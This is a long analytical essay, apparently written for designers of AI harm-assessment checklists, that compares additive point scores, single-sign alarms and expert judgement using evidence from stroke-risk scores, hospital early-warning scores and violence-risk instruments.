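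The effect also changed over time, and the point for female sex stopped being useful within about ten years. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* (Teppo, Lip and colleagues, 2024) examined 144,879 Finnish patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. In 2007 and 2008, when women had more strokes, the version with the sex point was better at sorting patients into low, moderate and high risk. By 2017 and 2018, the difference between the sexes had largely gone, and the version without the point was marginally better.

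In the early Finnish data, the two versions ranked patients about equally well even though one sorted them better. Lam and colleagues also found little difference in ranking. The AUC for clots was 0.632 with the sex point and 0.637 without it, a difference well within chance. Yet among the 3,747 patients who took no anticoagulants, women's adjusted hazard ratio for stroke compared with men was 1.86 (95% interval 1.03 to 3.33). If that figure is right and women and men are otherwise similar, a score that ignores sex and is correct on average would understate women's risk by about a quarter and overstate men's by more than a third. The hazard ratio is very uncertain, but the AUC gives almost no sign of such errors.

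The ESC firmly recommends anticoagulants at a score of 2 or more and says doctors should consider them at a score of 1. Two smaller studies looked at who falls below 2. In *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation*, removing the sex point moved 3.2% of women below it. In *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, where all the patients had already had a stroke, 11 of 81 women scored 1 or less without the point, compared with 1 of 80 men. Both results assume the same cut-off for both versions of the score. Under guidelines that set women's cut-off a point higher, the same women would have fallen below it even with the sex point.

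### More flexible models

Random forests and neural networks can find interactions without anyone specifying them in advance. If interactions mattered a great deal for ranking patients, these models should usually beat plain logistic regression. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed such comparisons in 2019 and found little average gain over logistic regression.

Oexner, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) later found similar results in a much larger comparison, *Comprehensive benchmarking of machine learning methods for risk prediction modelling*, which used UK Biobank data on about 240,000 people. They predicted cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease from five sets of predictors, ranging from age and sex alone to 685 variables. With all the variables, additive Cox models came first in all 15 rankings. With a standard set of clinical measurements, a neural network did best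 for cardiovascular disease, but its C-index was only 0.002 higher than the basic Cox model's.

XGBoost, one of the flexible methods, did so badly that its result is weak evidence about interactions. Its C-index for cardiovascular disease was 0.155 below the basic model's, which seems more likely to reflect the software's settings for this kind of data than a lack of interactions. The other flexible models were much closer to the additive ones.

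Oexner and colleagues measured only discrimination. They argue that it matters more than calibration in prevention, because health services want to find the people at highest risk and because statisticians can recalibrate a model that ranks people well. Recalibration can correct errors that affect everyone with the same score equally, but it doesn't help the two smokers in the earlier example, whose estimates were 8% and 12.8%. It changes the estimates but normally keeps their order, so the older smoker would still rank above the younger one. To fix that, statisticians would have to add the interaction or recalibrate each age group separately.

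These results therefore disagree with survivalFM's less than the titles suggest. In both, interactions typically change the ranking by a few thousandths at most, and the main disagreement is over whether a change that small is worth having.

### When experts choose the questions

AI checklists rely on expert judgement, so a comparison of expert scores with scores fitted to data would be especially useful. Vergouw, Heymans and colleagues (2011) come close to this comparison in *Prediction of persistent shoulder pain in general practice*. They asked 41 British and Dutch specialists, mostly family doctors and physiotherapists, what predicts shoulder pain that lasts for three months. The panel narrowed a list of 65 candidates to ten over three anonymous rounds, and 97% of those in the last round accepted the final list.

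The researchers then built three models with data from 587 patients:

| How the predictors were chosen | AUC | AUC corrected for optimism |
|---|---|---|
| By the panel, as yes/no answers | 0.656 | 0.627 |
| By the panel, as full scales where possible | 0.679 | 0.651 |
| By statistical selection | 0.702 | 0.688 |

The panel chose only the questions. A regression set the weights in all three models, so the study can't show how well points chosen by experts would have worked. The statistical model also had an advantage because the researchers selected its predictors using data from the same patients they tested it on, so the true gap between experts and statistics may be smaller than 0.04.

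The fitted weights are more informative than the AUCs. Every panel member in the third round wanted to keep neck pain on the list, but its coefficient was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. Severe pain at the first visit had a clearly negative coefficient, meaning that patients who started with more pain were less likely to have persistent pain. This may be partly because the study counted a 50% improvement as recovery and their pain had more room to fall. A panel that gave points for severe pain would therefore have raised the scores of patients at lower risk. Dawes's finding that additive scores can predict well even when the sizes of the weights are wrong assumes that their signs are right.

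Ten experts on the panel suggested adding pain in several parts of the body, which was missing from the researchers' original list. The final statistical model included three related predictors: lower back pain, pain in both shoulders and pain elsewhere in the arm.

Converting the experts' predictors to yes/no answers by splitting them at the median also lowered the AUC, from 0.679 to 0.656. That drop is as large as the difference between the better expert model and the statistical one. Most of the panel had said they preferred simple yes/no predictors.

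### Using these results for AI assessment

Nikolić and colleagues found that the thrombosis score, which uses whole-number points, performed only slightly worse than an equation fitted to recorded clots. This suggests that whole-number points need not be too crude. However, officials who score AI systems have no such equation for comparison, so they can't know how far their points are from good ones, or whether any of them have the wrong sign.

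Getting that equation would take even more data than Dawes's rule of thumb suggests, because harmful cases are scarce. Nikolić and colleagues had 221 clots for 12 coefficients, or about 18 clots per coefficient. At the same ratio, the Canadian tool would need about 1,200 recorded cases of harm. If one assessed system in 20 caused serious harm, officials would have to follow up about 24,000 systems, even for an equation without interactions.

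Designers can apply some of the medical lessons without outcome data. The two blood sugar tests show that questions can overlap, and designers can look for overlap by reading their own checklist. For example, the Canadian tool adds points if an algorithm is secret and more points if it is hard to explain. If either is enough to stop a claimant from finding out why an application failed, having both adds little to that harm, but the total counts each in full.

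The Finnish results suggest that the weights in an AI harm checklist will need regular review, since AI systems change much faster than the causes of stroke. Finland records its strokes, so researchers there could notice that the sex point no longer helped predict them. An AI office without similar records of AI harms could keep an outdated weight for years.

The small gains from adding interactions to medical scores are a poor guide to the gains in AI harm assessment. Cholesterol, age and blood pressure each raise the risk somewhat on their own, and most of their interactions change that effect only slightly. But engineers often design AI safeguards to back each other up, so losing two together can be far worse than losing either one. I expect fewer important interactions among AI risk factors than among medical ones, but I expect them to be larger.

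Cardiologists also make some decisions without the sum. The ESC recommends anticoagulants for all patients with atrial fibrillation who have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or cardiac amyloidosis, two diseases of the heart muscle, whatever their score. This is a trigger rule, and it needs evidence only about patients with those two diseases. The ESC grades that evidence B and the evidence for the score's cut-off C.

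## Totals compared with single-sign alarms in hospitals

Nurses in British hospitals spot patients who are getting worse by adding up points for their readings, and the same system has a separate alarm for any single extreme reading. Hospitals have already tested both adding risks up and reacting to the worst one, as Australia's maximum rule does, and AI assessments face the same choice. Hospitals also learn within about a day whether a score was right.

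The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the current system, NEWS2. A nurse gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, for a maximum of 20. A total of 5 calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, and a total of 7 calls for a team with critical care skills. NEWS2 also has a trigger rule: a score of 3 on any one sign calls for an urgent review, whatever the total.

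The table scores two invented patients with the points in the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017).

| Sign | First patient | Points | Second patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 97% | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 | 88 | 3 |
| Pulse | 100 | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
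| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 1 | 36.8 °C | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | | 3 |

The first patient has no extreme reading and gets an urgent review only because the mild abnormalities add up. The second patient's total is low, so only the single-sign alarm guarantees an urgent review. A maximum rule, which ranks patients by their worst reading, would put the second patient first, because that patient's worst reading scores 3 and the first patient's scores 2.

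In the original 2012 version, a score of 3 on any one vital sign counted the same as a total of 5, because the designers worried that staff would ignore an extreme reading if the total was low. At that cut-off, the alarm works like a plain sum in which an extreme reading is worth 5 points instead of 3. One such reading always reaches the cut-off, and patients without one still need 5 points from milder readings. Testing this alarm therefore mostly shows how much weight an extreme reading deserves, and gives little evidence about whether vital signs interact.

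### What the extra alarm caught

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, ran that test on 942,887 sets of readings from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. They looked for deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care within 24 hours. At the time, the hospital required staff to call for help only at a total of 6, so a score of 3 on one sign did not automatically lead to treatment that could have changed the result.

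| Total | Includes a single 3? | Odds of any of these outcomes, compared with a total of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.20 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 4 | No | 0.41 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.54 |
| 5 | Either | 1.00 |

The second patient's odds would be about a quarter of the first patient's, although the 2012 rules treated them alike. At the same total, patients with a single 3 did slightly worse than patients without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each extra point roughly doubled the risk, so NEWS, like the stroke score CHADS2, adds points to represent risks that multiply.

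Jarvis and colleagues then compared the workload with and without the single-sign alarm. Using the total alone, staff would have had to call a doctor 220 times a day. With the alarm as well, they would have had to call 307 times, or 40% more often. The number of outcomes preceded by at least one call would have risen from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, so each extra case caught would have cost nearly 1,000 extra calls. (The study's dates span about 400 days, but its daily averages use 488, so the percentages are safer than the counts.)

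The total alone caught 93.6% of outcomes, and adding the single-sign alarm raised that to 96.3%. This is correctly reported as a 3% improvement in detection, which sounds negligible, but the share of outcomes that nobody was warned about fell by about two fifths, from 6.4% to 3.7%. Whether that is worth 87 more calls a day depends on what else the doctors would be doing.

One extreme reading, a temperature of 35 °C or below, did carry a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep single-sign alarms but set them at more extreme values than those that now score 3.

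The study may understate the danger of single extreme readings. Staff could always call for help if they were worried, and a very low blood pressure is more likely to worry them than four slightly abnormal readings. If patients with one extreme reading got treatment sooner, some would have avoided the outcomes the researchers counted. Several of the researchers had helped develop the score from which NEWS derives, and some had a financial interest in the software that recorded the readings.

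The college accepted the main finding. In NEWS2, a score of 3 on a single sign no longer ranks equally with a total of 5, and the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) labels it low to medium risk. That score still leads to an urgent review, and the revision also made new confusion worth 3 points, so new confusion alone is enough to prompt one.

### Calling a team for any one sign

Some hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, call an emergency team as soon as any one sign passes a limit, instead of using a total. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues applied 44 such rules to 2.2 million sets of readings, again from Portsmouth, in *A comparison of the ability of the physiological components of Medical Emergency Team criteria* (2016). The table gives their results for two of the rules, and for NEWS totals that performed similarly, converted to numbers per 10,000 sets of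 readings. About 92 of those 10,000 sets would be followed by death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within a day.

| Rule | Caught, out of 92 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign past an extreme limit, such as a pulse above 130 | 39 | 470 |
| NEWS total of 6 or more | 52 | 480 |
| Any one sign past a milder limit, such as a pulse above 120 | 66 | 2,820 |
| NEWS total of 4 or more | 70 | 1,480 |

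A NEWS total of 6 catches a third more cases than the stricter single-sign rule, with nearly the same number of false alarms. The looser rule catches many more cases than the stricter one, but a NEWS total of 4 catches even more, with about half the false alarms. None of the 44 rules did better than NEWS when Smith and colleagues varied the NEWS cut-off.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, found a similar result elsewhere, in 1.5 million stays at 28 hospitals in California and Illinois. Testing elsewhere matters because a total could have an unfair advantage in the hospital where its forerunner was developed. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.87 and 0.86 for NEWS in the two states, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for Between the Flags, a single-sign system. Some of that gap may reflect the larger number of possible NEWS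 totals, because a rule with few possible results leaves many patients tied.

NEWS also grades each sign, whereas most single-sign rules depend only on whether it has passed a limit. A 2015 study, *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores*, tested a version of NEWS that gives each sign 0 or 1. Of the other scores compared, only standard NEWS did better than this version. So counting how many signs are abnormal seems to provide much of the benefit, although the researchers warn that the simpler version could add a lot of work.

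Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, argue instead for single-sign alarms. Their hospital near Chicago calls a team for any one of 14 signs. Of 182 calls, 158 were for patients whose NEWS total would have been 4 or less, and 46 of those patients went to intensive care.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Gazmuri and colleagues gave NEWS points only for the signs that prompted the call, so the totals seem to omit the milder abnormalities that a total is meant to pick up. The sample also excludes patients whom a total would have flagged but the single-sign system missed. The hospital had three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions, a lower rate than those reported elsewhere, but with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000.

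Their better point is that the list is incomplete. Nearly half of the signs that led to a call had no equivalent in NEWS, and the second most common was a general concern about the patient. Changing the weights on vital signs would not add the missing signs. The Royal College of Physicians also tells staff that concern about a patient should override the score.

### How much machine learning adds

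As with other medical scores, a machine-learning model that predicts better than a simple total may be picking up interactions. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared three commercial AI scores with three simple ones in 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or was moved from a ward to intensive care.

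| Score | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | Point sum | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Point sum | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 |
| MEWS (an older score) | Point sum | 0.757 |

eCART was the only AI score that clearly beat NEWS, and its advantage would matter on a ward. At a cut-off chosen to match a NEWS total of 5, eCART would have raised an alarm for 36% fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed eCART, and the paper lists an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that sells it.

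The comparison can't show how much of eCART's lead comes from interactions. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes eCART as a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees and can represent interactions. But eCART also uses information that NEWS ignores, such as laboratory results. *MEWS++*, another machine-learning score, likewise added more variables, exact values instead of bands, and trends over time, all at once.

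*Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration* compares models built from different information about the same patients, so the gain over NEWS can be roughly divided by source. NEWS had a C-statistic, which is on the same scale as the AUC, of 0.652. A new model using only vital signs scored 0.692, adding laboratory tests raised it to 0.726, and adding continuous heart monitoring raised it to 0.742. More than half of the total gain of 0.090 therefore came from extra measurements. The other 0.040 is the most that interactions could explain, and it also includes any gain from better weights, smoother curves and fitting the model to local patients. This is one study, and eCART's lead may divide differently.

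The newest work also emphasises missing information. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* criticises NEWS2 for its many false positives and for leaving out age, frailty and laboratory results.

NEWS2 contains one interaction that doctors wrote in by hand. Some patients with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can harm them. For these patients, an oxygen saturation of 97% scores 0 if they are breathing air and 3 if they are on oxygen. NEWS2 did not rank such patients by risk any better than the original score did. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score and the National Early Warning Score 2* covered 251,266 admissions and reports that, among patients at risk of retaining carbon dioxide, the C-statistic for death within 24 hours was 0.860 for NEWS2 and 0.881 for the original. The interaction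 may not explain the lower figure, because the revision also changed which low readings score points for these patients. The interaction was also meant partly to stop staff from giving too much oxygen, which a C-statistic doesn't measure.

### Choosing a rule for AI assessments

These studies support using totals rather than single-sign rules to rank patients, but they don't show where to set an alarm. In the Yale hospitals, lowering the NEWS cut-off from 7 to 5 would have caught 2,817 more deteriorations and flagged 63,810 more patients, about 23 for each extra case. A hospital with doctors to spare might accept the extra alarms, but one where doctors already ignore half their calls might save more lives with the higher cut-off. Officials who assess AI systems must likewise weigh the work of reviewing a harmless system against the harm a dangerous one could do if they missed it.

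Totals may do better in hospitals than in AI assessments because vital signs are mostly symptoms of the same underlying illness. The Royal College of Physicians notes that it is very uncommon for one sign to be badly disturbed while the others stay normal, so four mild abnormalities support each other as evidence that a patient is ill. Many items on an AI checklist have no such common cause. For example, a data security score, whether high or low, is poor evidence of whether a benefits decision can be reversed.

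Nurses also repeat a patient's readings, whereas an AI assessment may stand for months. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), they do so at least every 12 hours for a total of 0, every four to six hours for a total of 1 to 4, and every hour when any single sign scores 3 or the total reaches 5.

When Jarvis and colleagues used one random set of readings from each stay, a total of 5 caught only 70.5% of outcomes, and adding the single-sign alarm raised that to 75.2%. With all the readings, the total alone caught 93.6%, so repeating the measurement helped far more than adding the alarm. Officials could also reassess AI systems more often. But while a patient's readings change as the illness gets worse, a department that fills in the same questionnaire six months later may give the same answers about a system that has become more dangerous.

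## Formulas and structured judgement in predicting violence and reoffending

An experienced assessor may notice that two facts in a file are dangerous together, while a checklist that adds up points gives each fact a fixed weight. Psychologists have argued for most of a century about whether noticing such combinations makes assessors more accurate. They can test this because official records often show whether people commit further offences after leaving prison or hospital.

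Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison of the two methods to 1928. The sociologist Burgess simply counted the favourable and unfavourable factors, from a list of 21, in the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

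A study from 1941 is closer to an AI checklist, because its weights came from judgement. Wittman assigned points to 30 items based on how often earlier studies mentioned them and how important those studies considered them. She then used the total to predict how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across five categories of outcome, the scale was right for 81% of patients, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right for 45%. Many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, so the scale's advantage did not come from more objective data.

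### Meehl's argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished the information people use from the way they combine it. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps in a meeting. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as a sum, an equation or a table produces the prediction. An interviewer's impression can go into a formula just as a test score can. In these comparisons, formulas did at least as well as clinicians, even when the clinicians had extra information.

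In a 1950 paper, Meehl described two true/false questions that are useless for diagnosis separately but give a perfect diagnosis together. Half the patients in each diagnostic group answer "true" to each question, but patients in one group always give the same answer to both and patients in the other always give different answers. Adding up points can't use this pattern, because a "true" to one question points to opposite diagnoses depending on the other answer.

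But when adding up the items misses a pattern, a human judge won't necessarily do better. Grove and Meehl imagine a supermarket where part of the bill is the price of hamburger multiplied by the price of cat litter. Shoppers would need the till even more than they do now. The obvious remedy for a combination known to matter is to put it in the formula, but that doesn't help when the assessor is the first person to notice the combination.

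### What the reviews found

Grove and colleagues later gathered 136 studies that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. The formula had less information than the clinicians in most studies and more in none. The reviewers counted a difference as meaningful if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct predictions. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the two methods were roughly equal in 64, and the clinicians did better in 8. Those eight had nothing obvious in common. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

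Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar advantage in a 2006 review of 67 studies. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, statistical prediction was 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behaviour.

Grove and Meehl also compared types of formula. Equations with fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well, which limits how far designers can rely on Dawes's results for equal weights. Formulas that let one factor change the effect of another beat those that didn't, but mostly because of one very large study by Lewis Goldberg. Without that study, formulas with interactions improved on clinicians' accuracy by only about two percentage points more than the other formulas did. The two types of formula came largely from different studies on different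 cases, so this difference is a rough indication of how much interactions help.

The evidence on offending is weaker than the size of these reviews suggests. In 2021, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined nine earlier reviews, which included 46 primary studies of unstructured judgement. Two thirds of the primary studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many used a legal or administrative decision as a substitute for a prediction. It is a poor one because a parole board, for example, may refuse release for reasons other than the risk of another offence.

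Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, discuss actual predictions from the Pennsylvania parole system. Interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most about 0.06 with later failure on parole, while an equation using three facts from the file reached about 0.22, and both are weak. The comparison also put the ratings at a disadvantage, because the board usually followed the interviewers' recommendations, so the people they considered most dangerous had less opportunity to reoffend.

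Viljoen and colleagues then did the review they had called for. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) includes only studies that compared the two directly, 31 in all, with 45,673 risk judgements. The tools' total scores predicted all three kinds of offending significantly better than unstructured judgement, even after the researchers allowed for bias in the studies. Better evidence therefore supports the old conclusion, at least when the comparison is with assessors who work without a list.

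### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one kind of exception. Suppose an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then a researcher learns that X has a broken leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody should trust the equation now. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but there may be hundreds of such rare facts, so a sizeable group of people could be affected by at least one.

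Clinicians often cite this example to defend overruling a formula. Grove and Meehl reply that the clinician and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so only their disagreements can make one more accurate overall. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. If that were usually the clinician, clinicians would do better overall, and the studies show that they don't.

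Grove and Meehl recognise a gap in this reasoning. Some disagreements with the formula come from a real "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the formula omits, and others come from careless weighing of ordinary facts. An invented example with 1,000 cases shows how the second kind can hide the first.

| Cases | Number | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both predict the same | 800 | 640 | 640 |
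| Clinician sees a rare decisive fact | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Clinician weighs ordinary facts differently | 180 | 64 | 116 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 760 |

Overall, the formula is right in 76% of cases and the clinician in 72%. But a clinician who followed the formula except in the 20 special cases would be right 772 times, more often than the formula or the clinician alone. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that clinicians might occasionally overrule a formula, with a high threshold for doing so. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

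They also explain why the original broken-leg example is so persuasive. Anyone can check that a leg is in a cast, and everybody knows how a cast limits movement. In a parole hearing, both the special fact ("he has matured") and its effect on reoffending are uncertain. Some facts about AI systems are closer to the broken leg. If the access log shows that nobody has opened the queue of cases awaiting human review for a month, an official can be nearly certain that human review is not catching errors, regardless of the answers on the questionnaire. An impression that the supplier is careless is much more like the claim that a prisoner has matured.

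### Do clinicians see patterns?

Goldberg tested clinicians on a task where many believed that patterns mattered. They had to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 patients, using profiles from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The 29 judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best was right 67%. A formula that added three of the scales, subtracted two others and applied a cut-off was right 70% of the time. In one version of the task, judges learned the correct diagnosis immediately after each of 861 judgements and were still less accurate than the formula.

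In 1970 Goldberg fitted an additive equation to each clinician's ratings, rather than to the actual diagnoses, and then used the equation to predict the diagnoses. Each of the 29 equations did better than the clinician it imitated. Grove and Meehl report that the effect is small but has appeared in 15 studies. The usual explanation is that people give the same fact more weight on one day than on another, whereas an equation always applies their average weights.

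Additive equations also reproduce experts' judgements rather well. In a 1968 study by Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer, nine radiologists judged whether stomach ulcers were malignant from combinations of symptoms. A formula that ignored all interactions could account for roughly 90% of the consistent variation in a typical radiologist's judgements.

That doesn't prove that radiologists add, because the ellipse experiment described earlier shows that a plain sum can closely match a rule made entirely of products. Goldberg's result is stronger evidence. If clinicians had been using valuable patterns, an equation without them should have predicted worse than the clinicians did. It predicted better, so any accuracy the clinicians gained from patterns was less than they lost by being inconsistent.

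### Two kinds of instrument

Most forensic services now choose between an actuarial instrument, which calculates the risk, and structured professional judgement, in which an assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then judges the overall risk. Few still choose between a formula and an unstructured opinion.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is a well-known actuarial instrument. Researchers built it from the records of 618 men at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, 31% of whom had a new violent offence within about seven years. It works as follows:

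1. The designers looked up how often men with a given characteristic reoffended violently.
2. They added one point for every five percentage points above the 31% average, and subtracted one for every five below it. A characteristic with a rate of 46% would get 3 points.
3. An assessor adds up the points for 12 items, for a total between −26 and +38.
4. A table divides the totals into nine bands and gives the rate of violent reoffending in each.

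On the VRAG, a diagnosis of schizophrenia subtracts 3 points because many of the other men in the hospital had personality disorders and long criminal records, so schizophrenia went with lower risk in that group. The weight reflects a comparison within one population and could mislead in another. In *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R*, Au, Naeem and colleagues (2026) describe the revised version's accuracy across different groups of offenders as still underexamined.

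Static-99 serves a similar purpose for men with sexual convictions. Its ten items include earlier sexual offences, earlier violence and whether any victim was a stranger, and nearly all of them come from official records. The revised version, Static-99R, subtracts up to 3 points for older men.

A single total can conceal which kind of offence is likely. *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction of Recidivism among Sex Offenders* (2011) compares three scales in 20 samples with 7,491 offenders. RRASOR is a short scale whose four items also appear in Static-99. After the researchers took the other scales into account, men with high RRASOR scores were less likely to commit violent or general offences. The overlap may explain this, because if two men have the same Static-99R total, the one with more points from RRASOR items must have fewer from the other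 items, which include his record of non-sexual violence. An AI score that adds privacy risks to risks of wrongful refusal has the same problem, because systems with equal totals may pose quite different risks to people.

The best-known structured instrument is the HCR-20, which covers 20 factors: ten from the person's history, five about current mental state and five about future circumstances. In the third version, from 2013, an assessor goes through these steps:

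1. Collect the information and record whether each factor is present, partly present or absent.
2. Judge how relevant each factor is to this person's violence.
3. Explain how the factors work together to produce violence in this case.
4. Describe plausible scenarios, including who might get hurt and what the warning signs would be.
5. Plan how to manage the risk, and rate the case low, moderate or high.

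Researchers often add up the HCR-20's factor ratings, but its designers tell clinicians not to. One factor can be enough for a high final rating, for example if a patient declares an intention to kill somebody and has the means to do it. The final rating also depends on considerations that a sum of points leaves out. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, a 2003 study by Douglas, Ogloff and Hart, explains that it reflects the relevance of the factors, "interactions among them", and how well supervision and treatment are likely to control them.

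### Summary ratings against item totals

Assessors using the HCR-20 score individual items and also give a final rating, so the two can be compared. If assessors notice combinations of items that matter, their final ratings should predict violence better than the sum of their item scores.

Douglas, Ogloff and Hart ran this test on 100 patients whom courts had found not criminally responsible and the hospital had later released. The final ratings predicted violence in the community even after the researchers accounted for the item total. This is evidence for judgement but not specifically for interactions, because an assessor may have weighted the items better than a plain sum does, or used something in the file that none of the 20 items covers. The sample was also small, and two of the researchers had helped write the HCR-20.

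Palo Alto University cites a 2013 review in which studies by an instrument's own designers reported roughly twice the predictive validity that independent studies did. The difference appeared for both actuarial and structured instruments.

Guy's *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk* (2008) combined 113 reports. Among structured professional judgment instruments, final ratings predicted better than totals or subscales. In the 44 samples that allowed a comparison with actuarial instruments, neither approach was clearly better. Because a rating with only three levels leaves many people tied, matching a long numerical scale is a stronger result than it looks. In *The association between structured professional judgment measure total scores and summary risk*, Chevalier (2017) objects that many studies omit the final rating and test only a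 total that clinicians are not supposed to use.

Different assessors may not see the same combinations of items. Cheng, Haag and Olver had four people rate the same 32 inpatients from archived files with the HCR-20. The raters largely agreed on the final risk levels, but the items that predicted those levels differed from one rater to another. They may have reached the same answer for different reasons, which would be worrying if the reasons determine the treatment plan. The differences could also be noise, because a regression with 20 items and 32 patients has fewer than two patients per item, and many of the items probably overlap.

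Broader comparisons mostly find that actuarial and structured instruments perform about equally well. One review that Palo Alto University summarises found this for predicting violence, across 68 studies with 25,980 participants. Another review, from 2012, covered 24,827 people and found no significant difference between types of instrument. Among those whom violence instruments classed as high risk, 41% went on to commit violence, and among those classed as low risk, 91% did not.

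Those percentages depend heavily on how common violence is. Suppose an instrument flags 70% of people who will be violent and 30% of those who won't. If 30% of the group will be violent, half the people it flags will be. If only 5% will be violent, that figure falls to 11%, although the instrument distinguishes violent from non-violent people equally well. *The key role of base rates* (Weber, Schnyder and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this dependence in its review of four instruments. For AI systems, nobody knows the base rate of serious harm, so an official can't say what share of "high" ratings would be false alarms.

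Research teams' results may also not carry over to a busy ward. *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment* criticises services for requiring the instrument while ignoring problems with it in routine practice. Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, in *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, question how well existing study designs match clinical use.

### When assessors overrule a score

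Some services calculate an actuarial score and then let the assessor change it, the arrangement Grove and Meehl wanted researchers to study. In a 2009 review of sex offender assessments, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found three studies of such overrides. In all three, the adjusted ratings predicted reoffending less accurately than the original scores.

Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo reported the same in 2012 for a general reoffending inventory in Ontario. Assessors there mostly used the override to raise the risk level, and used it more often for sex offenders than for others. Unlike a broken leg, which is supposed to be a rare fact about one person, a sexual offence is a known characteristic of a whole group, so designers can test it and include it in the formula if it helps.

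Overrides may be better than they look, for two reasons. An assessor who raises someone's risk level may be judging how serious another offence would be rather than how likely it is. And if the higher level brings closer supervision that prevents reoffending, the override counts as a mistake. Neither point shows that overrides improve prediction, and an organisation that allows them would be wise to ask for the specific fact behind each one.

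Overrides and final ratings are made differently, which may explain part of the difference in results. An HCR-20 assessor has to set out how the factors fit together before rating the risk, and has no official total to correct. An assessor who overrides a score may need to write only a line or two.

### Direct tests of combinations

Researchers can also look for interactions in the data without using assessors. The largest early attempt was the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed about 1,000 patients after discharge from psychiatric hospitals in three American cities. In the first 20 weeks, 18.7% were violent.

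John Monahan, Henry Steadman and colleagues analysed 939 of these patients with classification trees. In a classification tree, the answer to each question determines the next question. The first might be about past arrests, followed by drug use for people with a serious record and violent fantasies for everybody else. A factor can therefore matter in one group and not in another. The researchers labelled a group low risk if its rate of violence was less than half the average, and high risk if it was more than twice the average. They then grew a new tree for the remaining people, and repeated this until no more groups qualified as low or high risk.

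The trees separated patients well, but an additive logistic regression ranked the same patients about as accurately. A tree can approximate a sum by splitting on similar variables in every branch, so branching alone is not evidence of an interaction.

Monahan and colleagues later combined several trees in a computer program and tested it on 157 new patients. The program predicted violence in 1% of the low-risk group and 64% of the high-risk group. The actual rates were 9% and 35%, or 9% and 49% under a somewhat broader definition of violence. The program still separated the groups, but its estimates were much too extreme, which is a common sign of overfitting. An additive score fitted to the same original patients would probably have lost some accuracy on new patients too.

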